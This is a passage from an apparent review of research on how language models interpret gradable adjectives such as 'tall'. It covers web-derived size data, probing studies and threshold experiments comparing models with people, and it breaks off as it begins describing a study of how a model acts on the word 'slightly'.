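The missing-sizes view combines two claims from different sources. The first is that models lack physical knowledge. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) lists size and weight among the things models know too little about, and largely blames the limits of text. The second is that combining words is not the main difficulty. According to *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), models that learn from images and captions can handle "yellow banana" by splitting it into two familiar parts,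 even though people write "green banana" more often. This works because colours look much the same on different objects, such as black shoes and a black horse. "Before" is harder to learn because "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". "Tall" falls somewhere in between, because its rule is constant but the height it implies varies enormously from noun to noun.

*Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* (2024) treats reporting bias as a likely cause of errors, but also notes that models trained on text learn a substantial amount about how things look. Text can indicate a teapot's size even if nobody states its height, because people write about lifting teapots with one hand and putting them in cupboards.

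Better knowledge of sizes would not answer a further sceptical argument, which concerns the speaker's intentions. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that the speaker's intention usually settles the comparison class. In one of its examples, a babysitter, Sita, says "Malik is quite tall" about a five-year-old of 130 cm. The average at that age is 102–109 cm (a figure the paper credits to ChatGPT), so her remark is true if she means tall for a five-year-old. If models have no such intentions, the same sentence from a model may have no definite meaning. Pavlick answers arguments of this type by saying that symbols can also have meaning through their use in calculation, as when someone adds up a column of figures without telling anyone the result. Even if a model has no intentions, it could still work out what Sita meant.

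### A building, a teapot and a norp

The three views make different predictions about the following questions:

- Is a 100-metre building tall?
- Is a 30 cm teapot tall, if most teapots are in fact 12 to 18 cm high but the question doesn't mention this?
- Is a 20 cm norp tall, given the statement that nearly all norps are 10 to 14 cm high?

"Norp" is an invented noun, and the teapot heights are only illustrative.

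| | Recall view | Composition view | Missing-sizes view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall building | right | right | right |
| Tall teapot | unreliable, or borrowed from phrases like "tall jug" | right, if text reveals how high teapots are | right that it is higher than most teapots, but unreliable about 30 cm |
| Tall norp | unreliable, and no consistent change if the stated sizes change | right, and changes with the stated sizes | right, and changes with the stated sizes |

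A correct answer about the building doesn't help us choose between the views, because the training text contains many statements about the heights of tall buildings. To answer correctly about the teapot, a model needs both a way of combining the words and some knowledge of teapots. The composition view predicts a correct answer there only if we also assume, as Piantadosi and Hill do, that text carries enough of this knowledge.

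The question about norps supplies the sizes, so a lack of knowledge about the world can't explain a wrong answer. The missing-sizes view predicts that a model will succeed with norps but fail with teapots. Failure with both would favour the recall view, provided the model can compare the numbers and interpret the question correctly. Four-year-olds succeeded at a similar task with pimwits, although they could see the objects.

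### Controls

To rule out the possibility that a model has memorized a phrase, researchers look for word pairs that rarely or never occur together. Of the 798 adjective-noun pairs in the data Ross and colleagues used, 180 never occur in C4, a large collection of web text. C4 only approximates the training text of models whose developers don't disclose it. *Black Big Boxes* (2024), a study of adjective order, instead counted pairs in a model's actual training text, batch by batch, and tested the model at intermediate stages of training.

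However, a model might get a rare phrase like "tall teapot" right by analogy, treating a teapot as a kind of jug. A better test would be a noun for something much larger or smaller than the things most like it, such as "bonsai". An analogy with "tall tree" would put the threshold for "tall bonsai" at many metres, which is far too high.

Invented nouns make a stricter test, because there is no earlier use of the noun to remember. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses them alongside familiar English to separate generalisation from memory. The rest of the prompt may still contain familiar material, so *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), which tests models on invented languages, also searched the web and eight training collections for key phrases from its tasks. For two of the tasks, it found that short sequences of words in those collections did not predict the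 correct answers. A researcher using "norp" would also have to avoid describing it as a sort of vase, because a model could then rely on an analogy with "tall vase".

Another control keeps the object the same and changes the sizes around it. If norps are usually 30 to 40 cm high, the 20 cm norp is no longer tall. A model that only associates "20 cm" with small things would give the same answer both times. Researchers can also do this with real nouns, for example by asking about a 90 cm building in a model village where most buildings are 30 to 60 cm high. *Is the Red Square Big?* (2019) applied the same idea to pictures, where a shape counted as big or not depending on the other shapes in the scene.

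Finally, a model may give the same answer to everything. For example, a model that always answers "yes" gets five of Dhar and colleagues' six inferences about red cars and small elephants right. Lake and Murphy found this behavior in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "A wolf has ___" for 19 animals, and it preferred "wings" to "legs" and "fins" every time. All 19 answers were wrong, but the same answer would have looked like knowledge on a list of birds. A fair test therefore needs a balance of "yes" and "no" answers, and preferably questions about both "tall" and "short".

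### Four questions of fact

The views disagree about the answers to four questions:

1. Do models, and the texts they learn from, contain enough information about the sizes of ordinary things? The missing-sizes view says no, while the composition view needs the answer to be yes if models are to judge real teapots correctly.
2. Where do models put the threshold for "tall", and does it move when the sizes change? On the recall view, it should follow familiar phrases instead of the sizes in the prompt.
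3. Do models reason correctly about unfamiliar combinations, even when analogy with familiar ones would give the wrong answer? Both the composition view and the missing-sizes view predict that they do, as long as the answer doesn't depend on an unstated size.
4. Do a model's internal states combine the meaning of "tall" with that of the noun, and does the model use the result when it answers? The recall view predicts that they contain only traces of the separate words and of remembered phrases.

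## What models and text collections know about the sizes of things

A model trained only on text has to learn the usual height of a teapot from what people write. Researchers were counting measurements on web pages before today's models existed, and their results are relevant to models because any information that simple counting can recover from web pages is also available for a model to learn.

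### Counting numbers on web pages

Narisawa and colleagues collected about 23 million numerical expressions from 100 million web pages to give a program numerical common sense. Their software converted each expression to a standard unit, so that "two kilograms" and "2 kg" both became 2,000 g, and stored it with the verb and the words attached to that verb. To judge the amount in "He is 204 cm tall", the program retrieves other lengths that occur in the same context, as in "He is 170 cm tall".

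The first of their two methods treats these numbers as the real spread of heights. An amount counts as large if it is in the top 5%, small if it is in the bottom 5%, and normal otherwise. Applied to the official American figures for 1988–1994, this rule would put the threshold for a tall man at 187.7 cm. The second method relies on writers' judgments. "He is only 160 cm tall" marks 160 cm as small, and "as many as" marks a number as large. The program ignores clues that conflict, such as "only 180 cm" on one page and "as high as 170 cm" on another.

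Three people labelled the amounts in 2,000 sentences, and the researchers tested both methods on clear cases where at least two people agreed. The method based on clues was right 62% of the time and the one based on the spread 59%. The spread method recognised 91% of the normal amounts but only 37% of the large ones and 10% of the small ones, a weakness that matters for "tall". A 5% cut-off may be too strict, given that four-year-olds called roughly the tallest third of the pimwits tall. Narisawa and colleagues also point out that numbers on the web can differ from those in the world. People write about imagined ten-million-dollar lottery wins, and shops boast about how many items they stock.

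Many objects never appear in text with a number for their size. Davidov and Rappoport, in *Extraction and Approximation of Numerical Attributes from the Web*, filled such gaps with comparisons. Their program searches for values, for limits ("the widest car is ...") and for statements that one thing is wider or taller than another. The limits help to remove errors. For example, the program found two widths for a Toyota Corolla, 1.695 m and 27 cm, and could reject the second because the narrowest car it had found was 88 cm wide. If the program finds no value for an object, it makes a crude estimate from the objects that the web pages compare it with. If web pages gave 10 cm for a cup and 24 cm for a jug, and said that a teapot is taller than a cup and shorter than a jug, the program would estimate the teapot's height at 17 cm, halfway between the two.

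### Relative size from verbs

People rarely write that a house is bigger than the person who lives in it, but they do write "Tyler entered his house", which implies it. Forbes and Choi (2017), in *Verb Physics*, used such verbs as evidence. Someone who throws a thing is usually bigger and heavier than the thing, so if people throw basketballs, people are probably bigger than basketballs. Knowing that people are bigger than basketballs is also evidence about what "throw" implies. The researchers gave their program the answers for 5% of the pairs of objects and 20% of the verb patterns. It then passed inferences back and forth between verbs and objects until it had an answer for the rest.

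Crowd workers supplied the correct answers by comparing 3,656 pairs of objects in size, weight, strength, rigidity and speed. On the test pairs, the program was right 70% of the time overall and 75% for size. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 51%, and a classifier that used only word vectors scored 66%. These results suggest that text contains a good deal of information about relative size, even where nobody states it. But interpreting "tall" requires heights, and a program can correctly rank a house as bigger than a person without having the height of either.

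### Distributions over Quantities

In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) again collected numbers, but on a much larger scale. Their resource, Distributions over Quantities (DoQ), records which measurements occur near which words in billions of English web pages. It covers ten quantities: time of day, price, length, area, volume, mass, temperature, duration, speed and voltage.

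A set of rules first finds the measurements and converts them to standard units, such as inches to metres. The rules require an explicit unit, so "New York was a scorching 110" is skipped. A parser, a program that works out the grammar of a sentence, then identifies the nouns, adjectives and verbs, and the system attaches the measurement to those nearby without checking whether it describes them. Finally, the system pools all the values for the same word and quantity. For "lion" and mass, this gives a distribution from which a median or range can be calculated.

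The same procedure works for a noun with a modifier. In "The fast car was driving 50 miles per hour", the parser identifies "fast" as a modifier of "car", so the system stores 50 mph under "fast" with "car" as its head noun, as well as under "car" alone. The speeds of fast cars can then be compared with the speeds of cars in general. In principle, DoQ could show in the same way how "tall" shifts the distribution for "building". However, it would only record how people have used the phrase, so it would contain nothing about "tall lectern" unless people had written about tall lecterns and given measurements.

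Since a nearby number often belongs to something else, the researchers added filters. They discarded sentences containing "not", "no", "without", "neither" or "nor". Stricter versions of the resource count a measurement only if it is within ten words, or three words, of the object. A third filter removes rare combinations. The next table gives the number of entries that remain at each level. Each entry pairs a quantity with a word and, if the word has one, its head noun.

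| Occurrences on the web | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| any number | 117,953,900 | 2,513,033 | 2,121,448 |
| more than 5 | 16,188,215 | 598,563 | 603,799 |
| more than 100 | 1,497,753 | 130,534 | 160,060 |
| more than 1,000 | 266,655 | 40,518 | 51,625 |

Only about 0.3% of the 122.6 million entries have more than 1,000 occurrences. This matters because estimating where the top few per cent of a distribution begins takes many more values than estimating its middle.

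To evaluate DoQ, Elazar and colleagues widened each median to a range between powers of ten and asked three people whether this range overlapped with the object's typical one. For example, the median speed for "car" was 99.7 km/h, which gave a range of 10–100 km/h. The raters accepted 69% of the 1,271 ranges, including 79% of those for length and 61% of those for mass. Raters in India accepted 58% of the price ranges, while raters in the United States accepted 76%. The Indian raters said that a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, but the American raters all said that it could. The two groups would presumably also disagree about what counts as an expensive suit, so a single collection of English web pages can't reflect both groups' standards.

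A resource could pass this test without distinguishing a tall man from a short one, because nearly every adult is between 1 and 10 metres tall. DoQ also mixes heights with widths and distances under "length". It did well on coarse comparisons, though. It identified the larger of two physical objects in 87.7% of 486 pairs, compared with 83.5% for an earlier method that used pictures as well as text.

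Elazar and colleagues also used DoQ to rank pairs of adjectives. They compared the two adjectives' distributions for each noun that both modify, then took the majority result across nouns. This was right 89% of the time on a small set of pairs from scales such as "minuscule" to "gigantic". All the mistakes were about intensity, as between "big" and "huge", and none confused the two ends of a scale.

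### An audit of the comparisons

DoQ at first did poorly on Forbes and Choi's comparisons, so Elazar and colleagues inspected a sample of 100. They agreed with only 57% of the recorded answers and judged 47% of the items not comparable. The comparisons included whether a father is bigger than clothes and whether a friend is stronger than a bed. New raters then went through 7,322 items, and the researchers dropped the 59.5% that the raters found not comparable or could not agree on. For the remaining items, the new answers matched the old ones almost perfectly, so the problem was mainly the choice of questions.

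The audit also found that about 95% of the test items included an object that had occurred in the training items. A program that has learned that a house is usually the bigger of two things can correctly compare a house with a thimble without any information about thimbles. In about another 3.5% of test items, the answer followed from two training items. If a person is heavier than a fox and a fox is heavier than a goose, a program can infer that a person is heavier than a goose. When Elazar and colleagues divided the data again to prevent both kinds of overlap, accuracy fell from 76% to about 70%. The 76%, the best result at the time, came from a method that Yiben Yang and colleagues published in 2018.

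The original figures are hard to interpret because overlap raises scores and meaningless questions lower them. On the cleaned-up questions, Yang's method scored 87% and the best version of DoQ scored 80%. Elazar and colleagues also built a new set of 4,773 comparisons between things of the same general kind, such as a skunk and a lemur. On these, DoQ scored 62% and Yang's method 57%, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 50%. Both methods were much better at comparing things of very different kinds than at comparing two animals or two vehicles, and "tall man" requires an even finer distinction, between one man and another.

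### The slowest car

The speeds that DoQ records for "slowest car" are surprisingly high. Elazar and colleagues attribute this kind of result to reporting bias, because people are more likely to write about exceptional things, and they exaggerate. Few people would record the speed of an old car going up a hill, but someone who reviews five sports cars may well give the top speed of the slowest.

Temperatures show the effect of exaggeration more clearly. According to DoQ, the two hottest countries are Turkey, at an average of 58.8 °C, and Libya, at 57.7 °C. Both figures are far too high for an average, and DoQ's temperature errors are generally in that direction. The figure for alfalfa is biased for a different reason. Writers mostly discuss alfalfa by the harvest, so DoQ gives its weight in tons, although a single plant weighs only grams, much less than a watermelon.

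If writers mention tall men's heights more often than other men's, a program that learns from their text could set its threshold for "tall" too high. If men's heights average 176 cm with a standard deviation of 7 cm, 5% of men are taller than about 188 cm. If writers mention the height of each of these men ten times as often as that of any other man, the tallest 5% will make up 34% of the heights in the text. The median height in the text will be about 180 cm instead of 176 cm, and a program that calls the top 5% of these heights tall will set its threshold at about 193 cm. It would not count a man of 190 cm as tall, and a test that checks only the power of ten would not detect the error.

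Elazar and colleagues consider DoQ fairly resistant to reporting bias because it draws on so many pages and doesn't need anyone to state that a lion is bigger than a wolf. This argument is convincing for people's tendency to leave out the obvious, but less so for exaggeration, since more pages would bring more exaggerated numbers. Still, a language model may not inherit all of the bias. Its training text may include tables of body measurements as well as news about unusually tall people, and it can use indirect evidence of the kind that Forbes and Choi found in verbs.

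### Early language models

*Birds have four legs?!* (Lin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) introduced NumerSense, which tests language models by having them fill a blank with a number word, as in "A bird usually has ___ legs". It mostly covers counts, such as legs and wheels, rather than sizes. RoBERTa-Large, an improved version of BERT, got 45.9% of 1,131 such sentences right, or 54.1% after extra training on similar sentences. People scored 89.7% from memory and 96.3% when they could consult Wikipedia.

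The models were also biased towards certain answers, as Lake and Murphy found with BERT. When the researchers put 1,000 random words into "a ___ usually has ___ legs", the larger version of BERT gave "four" an average probability of 39%, about twice that of "two". Adding an irrelevant adjective, such as "round" before "wheels", could also change the answer.

Zhang, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Do Language Embeddings Capture Scales?*, used probes instead of questions to test whether models encode sizes. They fed BERT sentences such as "The dog is heavy" and trained a linear probe on the resulting vectors to predict how DoQ's values for the dog's mass were distributed over 12 ranges, each covering roughly one power of ten. They did the same with ELMo, which also computes a word's vector from its sentence, and word2vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector. The table shows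 how often the range the probe rated most probable was also the most common one in DoQ.

| | Same answer for every object | word2vec | ELMo | BERT | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 24% | 30% | 43% | 42% | 57% |
| Mass | 15% | 26% | 36% | 33% | 54% |
| Price | 24% | 26% | 37% | 33% | 48% |

The upper limit is the score of a program that draws its answers at random from DoQ's distribution for each object. The best probes scored a little over halfway from the first column to the last. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the vectors contained significant information about sizes but far too little for common sense. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in DoQ, which the study treated as the correct answer. For "runner", DoQ's distribution has one peak for the length of a strip of cloth and another for the length of a race.

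The way numbers were written in the training text also made some difference. Zhang and colleagues trained a version of BERT on text in which they had rewritten every number in scientific notation, so that 314.1 became 3141 with a separate marker for its power of ten. Probes using this version decided which of two objects in Forbes and Choi's data was bigger or heavier with 76% accuracy, up from 71% with ordinary BERT and close to DoQ's 77%. But the new version chose the single most likely range slightly less often than ordinary BERT.

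None of these scores describes current models. NumerSense's 54% and the probe results come from models that were tiny by present standards, so they are no reason to think that a model of late 2026 doesn't know how many legs a bird has or roughly what a dog weighs. The same goes for two results from 2023. In *Cabbage Sweeter than Cake?* (2023), the DeBERTa model, trained on lists of properties, ranked things by height and size clearly better than GPT-3 did. Kondo, Sugawara and Aizawa (2023), in *Probing Physical Reasoning with Counter-Commonsense Context*, described situations where the usual size relations did not hold. The large models of the time could use words such as "in" and "into" to work out which object was bigger, but failed to use verbs and fell back on the objects' usual sizes.

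### Typical sizes, weights and prices in newer models

Newer tests suggest that models have a fair idea of typical sizes. *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?* (2025) reports that models trained only on text are good at judging the physical size of things named by concrete words, though also training them on images can improve their judgments substantially. This is evidence against the strongest form of the missing-sizes view, that text doesn't contain this information.

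*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models estimate numbers they are unlikely to have memorised. The researchers selected random subgroups from three large datasets, on health, pay and company finance. Models had to give a probability distribution for each of 178 quantities, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes, take medication for depression and have cholesterol above a certain level. They then compared the centre of each distribution with an estimate from a few randomly chosen members of the subgroup.

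Overall, a model's estimate was about as accurate as one based on five random members of the group. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than a sample of five in 74% of the health questions, but in only 37% of those about pay. It came closer than a sample of 30 patients 38% of the time. A sample of five can give a good estimate when people vary little. The average height of five random men typically misses the true average by only about 2.5 cm, again assuming a standard deviation of 7 cm. If models did equally well on men's heights, their estimates of the average would be good enough for most judgments about tall men. Five examples would be much less useful for company funding, where a few firms raise enormous sums.

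Weights and prices have mostly come up in practical applications. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a study of robots, a model that takes both images and text estimated the weights of five objects from pictures, with an average error of about 150 g. Adding the object's name and readings from the robot's joints did not significantly improve the estimates. An error of 150 g is large for a mug but trivial for a suitcase, and five objects are too few to support a general conclusion. In *QuantiPhy* (2025), models did poorly at estimating physical quantities from video, with GPT-5 scoring 32.6 out of 100, but the test requires measuring things in the picture as well as knowing their usual sizes.

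*LLP* (2025) reports that a model without special training came within 20% of the price for fewer than one in five of about 72,600 second-hand products. Second-hand prices depend heavily on condition and the seller, so a model could fail this test and still estimate a toaster's usual price accurately.

No one appears to have published a test of the newest models on the heights of ordinary objects, such as teapots and lecterns. *OpenEstimate* tested models from 2025 or earlier, so its scores are better read as a lower limit on what models can do now.

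### The spread of sizes

Since the threshold for "tall" depends on how much heights vary, a model also needs an estimate of the spread. The spread is different from the model's uncertainty about the average. A model may estimate with high confidence that American men average 175 cm, and also estimate that individual men range from 160 to 190 cm. *OpenEstimate* measures uncertainty about the average. The estimation questions in *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) also measure a model's uncertainty, since each has a single correct answer, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania.

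Epstein and colleagues asked three small commercial models for ranges that should contain the true answer 99% of the time. On average, the ranges contained it only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges were hardly wider at 99% confidence than at 90%, and contained the answer 64% and 63% of the time respectively. When the researchers instead calculated ranges from the probabilities the model gave to different answers, those ranges contained the answer 90% and 85% of the time. Epstein and colleagues suggest that models behave as if they were leaving out the tails of their own distribution. If models treated the spread of men's heights in the same way, they would put the threshold for "tall" too low, but these questions don't test that.

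Other studies come closer to measuring the spread. Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024), in *What Are the Odds?*, had models estimate percentiles and probabilities for real-world distributions. The models could do this, and a few examples or some real-world context helped. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) recovered GPT-4's expectations about six everyday quantities, including film running times and cake baking times, by repeatedly feeding its predictions back to it. The most likely values matched those of people, even for the reigns of the pharaohs, which people overestimate because they assume modern lifespans. But this doesn't show whether the spreads match too.

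When models simulate individual people, their answers usually vary too little. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) cites a very large study in which simulated people varied less than real ones on 154 of 164 measures. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) found the same for life satisfaction. Changing a person's stated income shifted Claude's average prediction but did not reproduce how real answers vary less as income rises. These studies are about opinions and feelings, so they suggest at most that models' answers about heights may also vary too little.

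The way researchers ask also affects the result. To get a distribution of human behaviour from a model, they can ask about individuals many times and pool the answers, or ask for the whole distribution at once. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compared the two methods and found that most general-purpose models were more accurate with the second. A model that answers "175 cm" whenever it is asked to invent a man may therefore still estimate correctly what share of men exceed 185 cm, so asking for that share would be the fairer test.

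### Knowing a number and using it

Some errors that look like ignorance of sizes may come from handling numbers badly. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested small open models on questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. The models were right only 50–70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Yet their internal states represented the sizes of the numbers much better than these answers suggested. A linear probe on those states could recover the numbers with an error of about 2.3% in simple artificial sentences and 19% in scientific papers.

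Models can make similar mistakes when comparing real things. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models comparing buildings, cities and other things sometimes rely on superficial cues instead of figures they may know. One possible cue is how closely a name is associated with certain keywords. A model using only that cue would rank the Red Fort in Delhi (33 m) as taller than the Colonius, a television tower in Cologne (266 m).

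*Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) found that models interpret exaggerated prices differently from people, and tested whether this was because the models had the wrong idea of what things cost. When asked how probable each of a range of prices was, the models gave answers that correlated strongly with people's (above 0.7). This is one of the few direct tests of whether models know the spread of a set of values. Because the models had roughly the right distribution of prices, the missing-sizes view does not explain why they interpreted the exaggerations differently.

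## Where models put the threshold

A model might correctly put the height of most teapots at 12 to 18 cm and still call a 15 cm teapot tall, or not call any teapot under 40 cm tall. To find a model's threshold, researchers ask for the same judgment at many sizes and see where the answer changes. Most of their prompts also state which sizes count as tall, or what the average is. That makes it easier to compare models with people, but it supplies most of the information that a model would otherwise have to infer from the noun, as it must with "building" in "tall building".

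### Early tests

An early study, *Pre-trained Language Models' Interpretation of Evaluativity Implicature* (Cong, 2022), tested whether language models infer that someone is tall, but it did not produce a numerical threshold. Cong adapted a scene from Brasoveanu and Rett's experiments with people. A detective reports that "Maria is tall", "Maria is as tall as Sophie" or "Maria is taller than Sophie", and the model says what the police chief can conclude. Cong gave this task to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and to Macaw, a much smaller question-answering model. Cong then converted each reply to a vector and measured its similarity to the vector for "Maria is tall". A high score suggests that the model inferred that Maria is tall.

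Both models scored highest on the plain sentence, which agrees with people's judgments. But people infer tallness from "as tall as" more readily than fullness from "as full as", while the models' scores mostly showed the reverse. The scores are hard to interpret, as Cong acknowledges, because a reply can follow from the report without resembling "Maria is tall". One of GPT-3's replies was that Maria is "taller than average". Taken literally, this puts the threshold at the average and makes about half of all people tall, but a similarity score can't show whether GPT-3 would apply the word that way.

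To measure the threshold numerically, Liu and colleagues (2023) included a test in their Adjective Scale Probe that tells a model that a 120 cm rod is long and an 80 cm rod is short. The model then judges whether it follows that a rod of a given length is long, for 40 lengths from 60 to 138 cm. People accepted lengths above 120 cm, and between 100 and 120 cm they grew steadily more willing to say yes as the length increased. The models, versions of BERT, DeBERTa and T0 that are small by today's standards, mostly accepted only 120 cm, the length the prompt had already called long.

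Each of the probe's eight tests has a version without numbers. In those versions, models tended to judge that a big rod must be gigantic and that a rod that isn't small must be big, which overlooks medium-sized rods. Their weakness at arithmetic did not seem to be the cause, since scores on the numerical questions did not reliably correlate with numerical reasoning ability.

One of the eight tests concerns the noun. If 120 cm is long for a rod, that doesn't establish which poles are long. Models did comparatively well here, but the correct answer is "it doesn't follow" at every length, so a model that always gives this answer would get full marks. The test also doesn't measure where models put the threshold for poles.

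Liu and colleagues then trained BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 questions from three of the tests, leaving out half of the adjectives, one of the four physical dimensions (such as temperature) and all sizes between the two fixed points. After this training, DeBERTa became gradually more likely to answer yes across the missing range, much as people did. This alone is weak evidence, because a network that has learned to answer no below 80 and yes above 120 has to switch somewhere in between. The larger DeBERTa's roughly human responses to "very", "relatively" and "not" are more impressive, because the training questions didn't cover those words. In the versions without numbers, however, the models succeeded only at ordering new adjectives, such as "big" and "gigantic", and still failed the tests they had not trained on. Liu and colleagues concluded that DeBERTa had picked up some information about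 degrees from ordinary text but needed extra training to apply it.

### Strong for a beginner

People disagree about where "strong" begins, so a model should ideally reproduce a spread of thresholds instead of a single one. Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, tested this with code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing computer code. Their prompt describes a game of tug-of-war in which players' strength averages 50, with a standard deviation of 20, and asks the model to translate English sentences into a programming language. "Jack is strong" becomes a condition of the form:

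strength(Jack) > θ

The researchers recorded the model's probability for this line of code with θ set to each value from 0 to 100 in steps of 10. These probabilities give a distribution over thresholds directly, whereas Lassiter and Goodman's model calculates one by reasoning about speakers. Sixty people, 30 in each of two experiments, set the threshold with a slider.

Before comparing the two, the researchers adjusted how concentrated the model's distribution was:

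P(θ) ∝ p(θ)^α

Here p(θ) is the model's original probability. An α above 1 sharpens the distribution, and an α below 1 flattens it. With α = 2, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. For each sentence, the researchers chose the α that gave the best match with people on the other sentences. The comparison is therefore better evidence about where the model's thresholds lie than about how widely they spread.

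The model put most of its probability above 50 for "strong" and shifted it higher for "very strong". Its distribution resembled people's for all the sentences about strength without negation, but for only half of those with it, such as "not weak". It did worse still with "weak" and "not strong", matching people only on a control sentence, "Jack has at most average strength". Otherwise it tended to put the threshold too high, so it counted some players as weak when people would not. The standard for a match was low, because the two distributions only had to be closer than randomly shuffled ones.

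The second experiment changed the comparison class. The prompt now described three leagues, with average strengths of 30 for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 70 for professionals. The sentences said that Jack was very strong, or had at least average strength, "for a beginner", "for a novice" or "for someone new to the game", with similar wordings for the other leagues. The model matched people on 17 of the 18 sentences. The exception was a "very strong" sentence that only alluded to the league.

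This result is hard to reconcile with the recall view, because the scale from 0 to 100 belongs to an invented game, and ordinary text is unlikely to contain the threshold for a very strong novice on it. The model had to connect "novice" with the beginners' league and move the threshold accordingly. But the prompt stated the league's average, so a model could do well by starting from that figure and adding something for "very". The experiment doesn't show where a model would put the threshold for "strong for a toddler" if the prompt didn't state how strong toddlers are.

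### Very tall plants and slightly tall ones

The most extensive comparison of models with people is *MASP* (Gao, Ding and Liu, 2025), which extends the Adjective Scale Probe to phrases such as "very tall" and "slightly tall". The dataset has over 80,000 questions, divided between Chinese and English. A typical question states that a 120 cm plant is tall and an 80 cm plant is short, and asks whether it follows that a plant of some other height is very tall. Each pair of statements comes with 40 heights between 60 and 140 cm. The adjective appears alone or with one of six modifiers, which the researchers rank from weakest to strongest as "somewhat", "slightly", "relatively", the plain adjective, "really", "very" and "extremely".

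The 11 models included GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and several sizes of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They received no examples. Rewording the instruction in four ways hardly changed the answers of the five models the researchers checked. Eighty people answered in Chinese and 40 in English, with 80 questions each.

"Very", "really" and "extremely" raised the threshold for both people and models. People's acceptance of "slightly tall" and "relatively tall" peaked in the middle of the scale, at around 110 cm, and then fell, since a plant of 138 cm is more than slightly tall. But the models' acceptance kept rising with height. Gao and colleagues took this as a failure to understand words that weaken an adjective.

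The difference may come partly from the fact that people and models answered different questions. People completed the sentence "A slightly tall plant is between __ cm and __ cm", which requires an upper limit. Models saw one height at a time and judged whether the statement followed from it. "Slightly tall" might then mean "at least slightly tall", just as "some of the guests left" can be true when all of them did. The study's definition of a correct answer supports this reading. For every modifier, it counts heights above 120 − δ as correct, where δ depends on the modifier, and it sets no upper limit. By that definition, a model is right to call a 138 cm plant slightly tall. To settle the matter, researchers would have to ask people the same yes-or-no question the models got.

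The next table shows how strongly five models' answers correlated with people's. A dash means none of the model's answers was yes, so a correlation can't be calculated.

| | English: plain | "very" | "relatively" | "slightly" | Chinese: plain | "very" | "slightly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
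| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | – | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.88 | – | 0.71 | – | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

The table omits English "somewhat" because its published figures are identical to those for the plain adjective in all 11 models, which is probably a copying error. In the remaining figures, the contrast between "very" and "slightly" is clearer in Chinese than in English, where Gemini did about equally well on both. Some failures were odder than a misplaced threshold. For example, Qwen2.5 72B did not accept "very" or "slightly" in English at any height. Models that scored higher on standard benchmarks generally matched people more closely.

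A model's answers can correlate highly with people's even when their thresholds differ. Suppose every person switched from no to yes at 110 cm and a model switched at 120 cm. Their answers would still correlate at about 0.7, even though the thresholds are 10 cm apart on a scale that covers only 80 cm.

To measure thresholds more directly, Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each height x:

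f(x) = A / (1 + e^(B(x − C))) + amp × e^(−(x − μ)² / (2σ²))

The first part is an S-shaped curve. When B is negative, it rises from 0 towards A, reaching A/2 at height C. With A = 1, B = −0.3 and C = 110, it gives 5% at 100 cm, 50% at 110 cm and 95% at 120 cm. The second part adds a bump of height amp and width σ, centred on μ, so acceptance can fall again, as people's did for "slightly tall".

Gao and colleagues interpret three of these numbers, treating A as confidence, C as the threshold, and σ as precision, where a smaller σ means more concentrated answers. These interpretations fit best in simple cases. C is the height at which half the answers are yes only if A is close to 1 and the bump adds little at that height, and σ means little if there is hardly any bump.

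As the modifiers became stronger, C rose for both people and models. People's threshold jumped within one or two steps along the list of modifiers, while the models' moved more gradually. People's confidence generally increased with the strength of the modifier, but models' confidence was highest for the plain adjective and lower for any phrase, whether "slightly tall" or "very tall". People also became more precise with stronger modifiers, but most models did not. So adding a word seems to make models less likely to say yes, as well as shifting their threshold.

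The evidence on negation is inconclusive. "Not very tall" covers any height below very tall, whereas "very not tall", an awkward phrase in English, suggests something very short. The paper's abstract reports that models fail to understand negated forms, but its results section concludes that they distinguish the two phrases correctly. No people answered the negation questions, so the human curves for them are theoretical predictions.

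MASP can't show how a noun affects the threshold, because the prompts already state which heights are tall and short. Replacing "plant" with "norp" would leave the correct answers unchanged. If the prompts didn't state these heights, the kind of plant would matter, since 120 cm is very tall for a tulip but very short for an oak. MASP does show that models can apply a stated standard to new heights and shift it in the right direction when "very" is added.

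### Turning "slightly" into a number

A model may have to act on a vague word rather than judge whether it applies. Tabach (2026) studied this in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025. The model controlled how a fictional team divided its time between three tasks and received instructions such as "Architects should spend slightly more time on innovation." Across 6,620 runs, only the starting situation and the word used in place of "slightly" changed.

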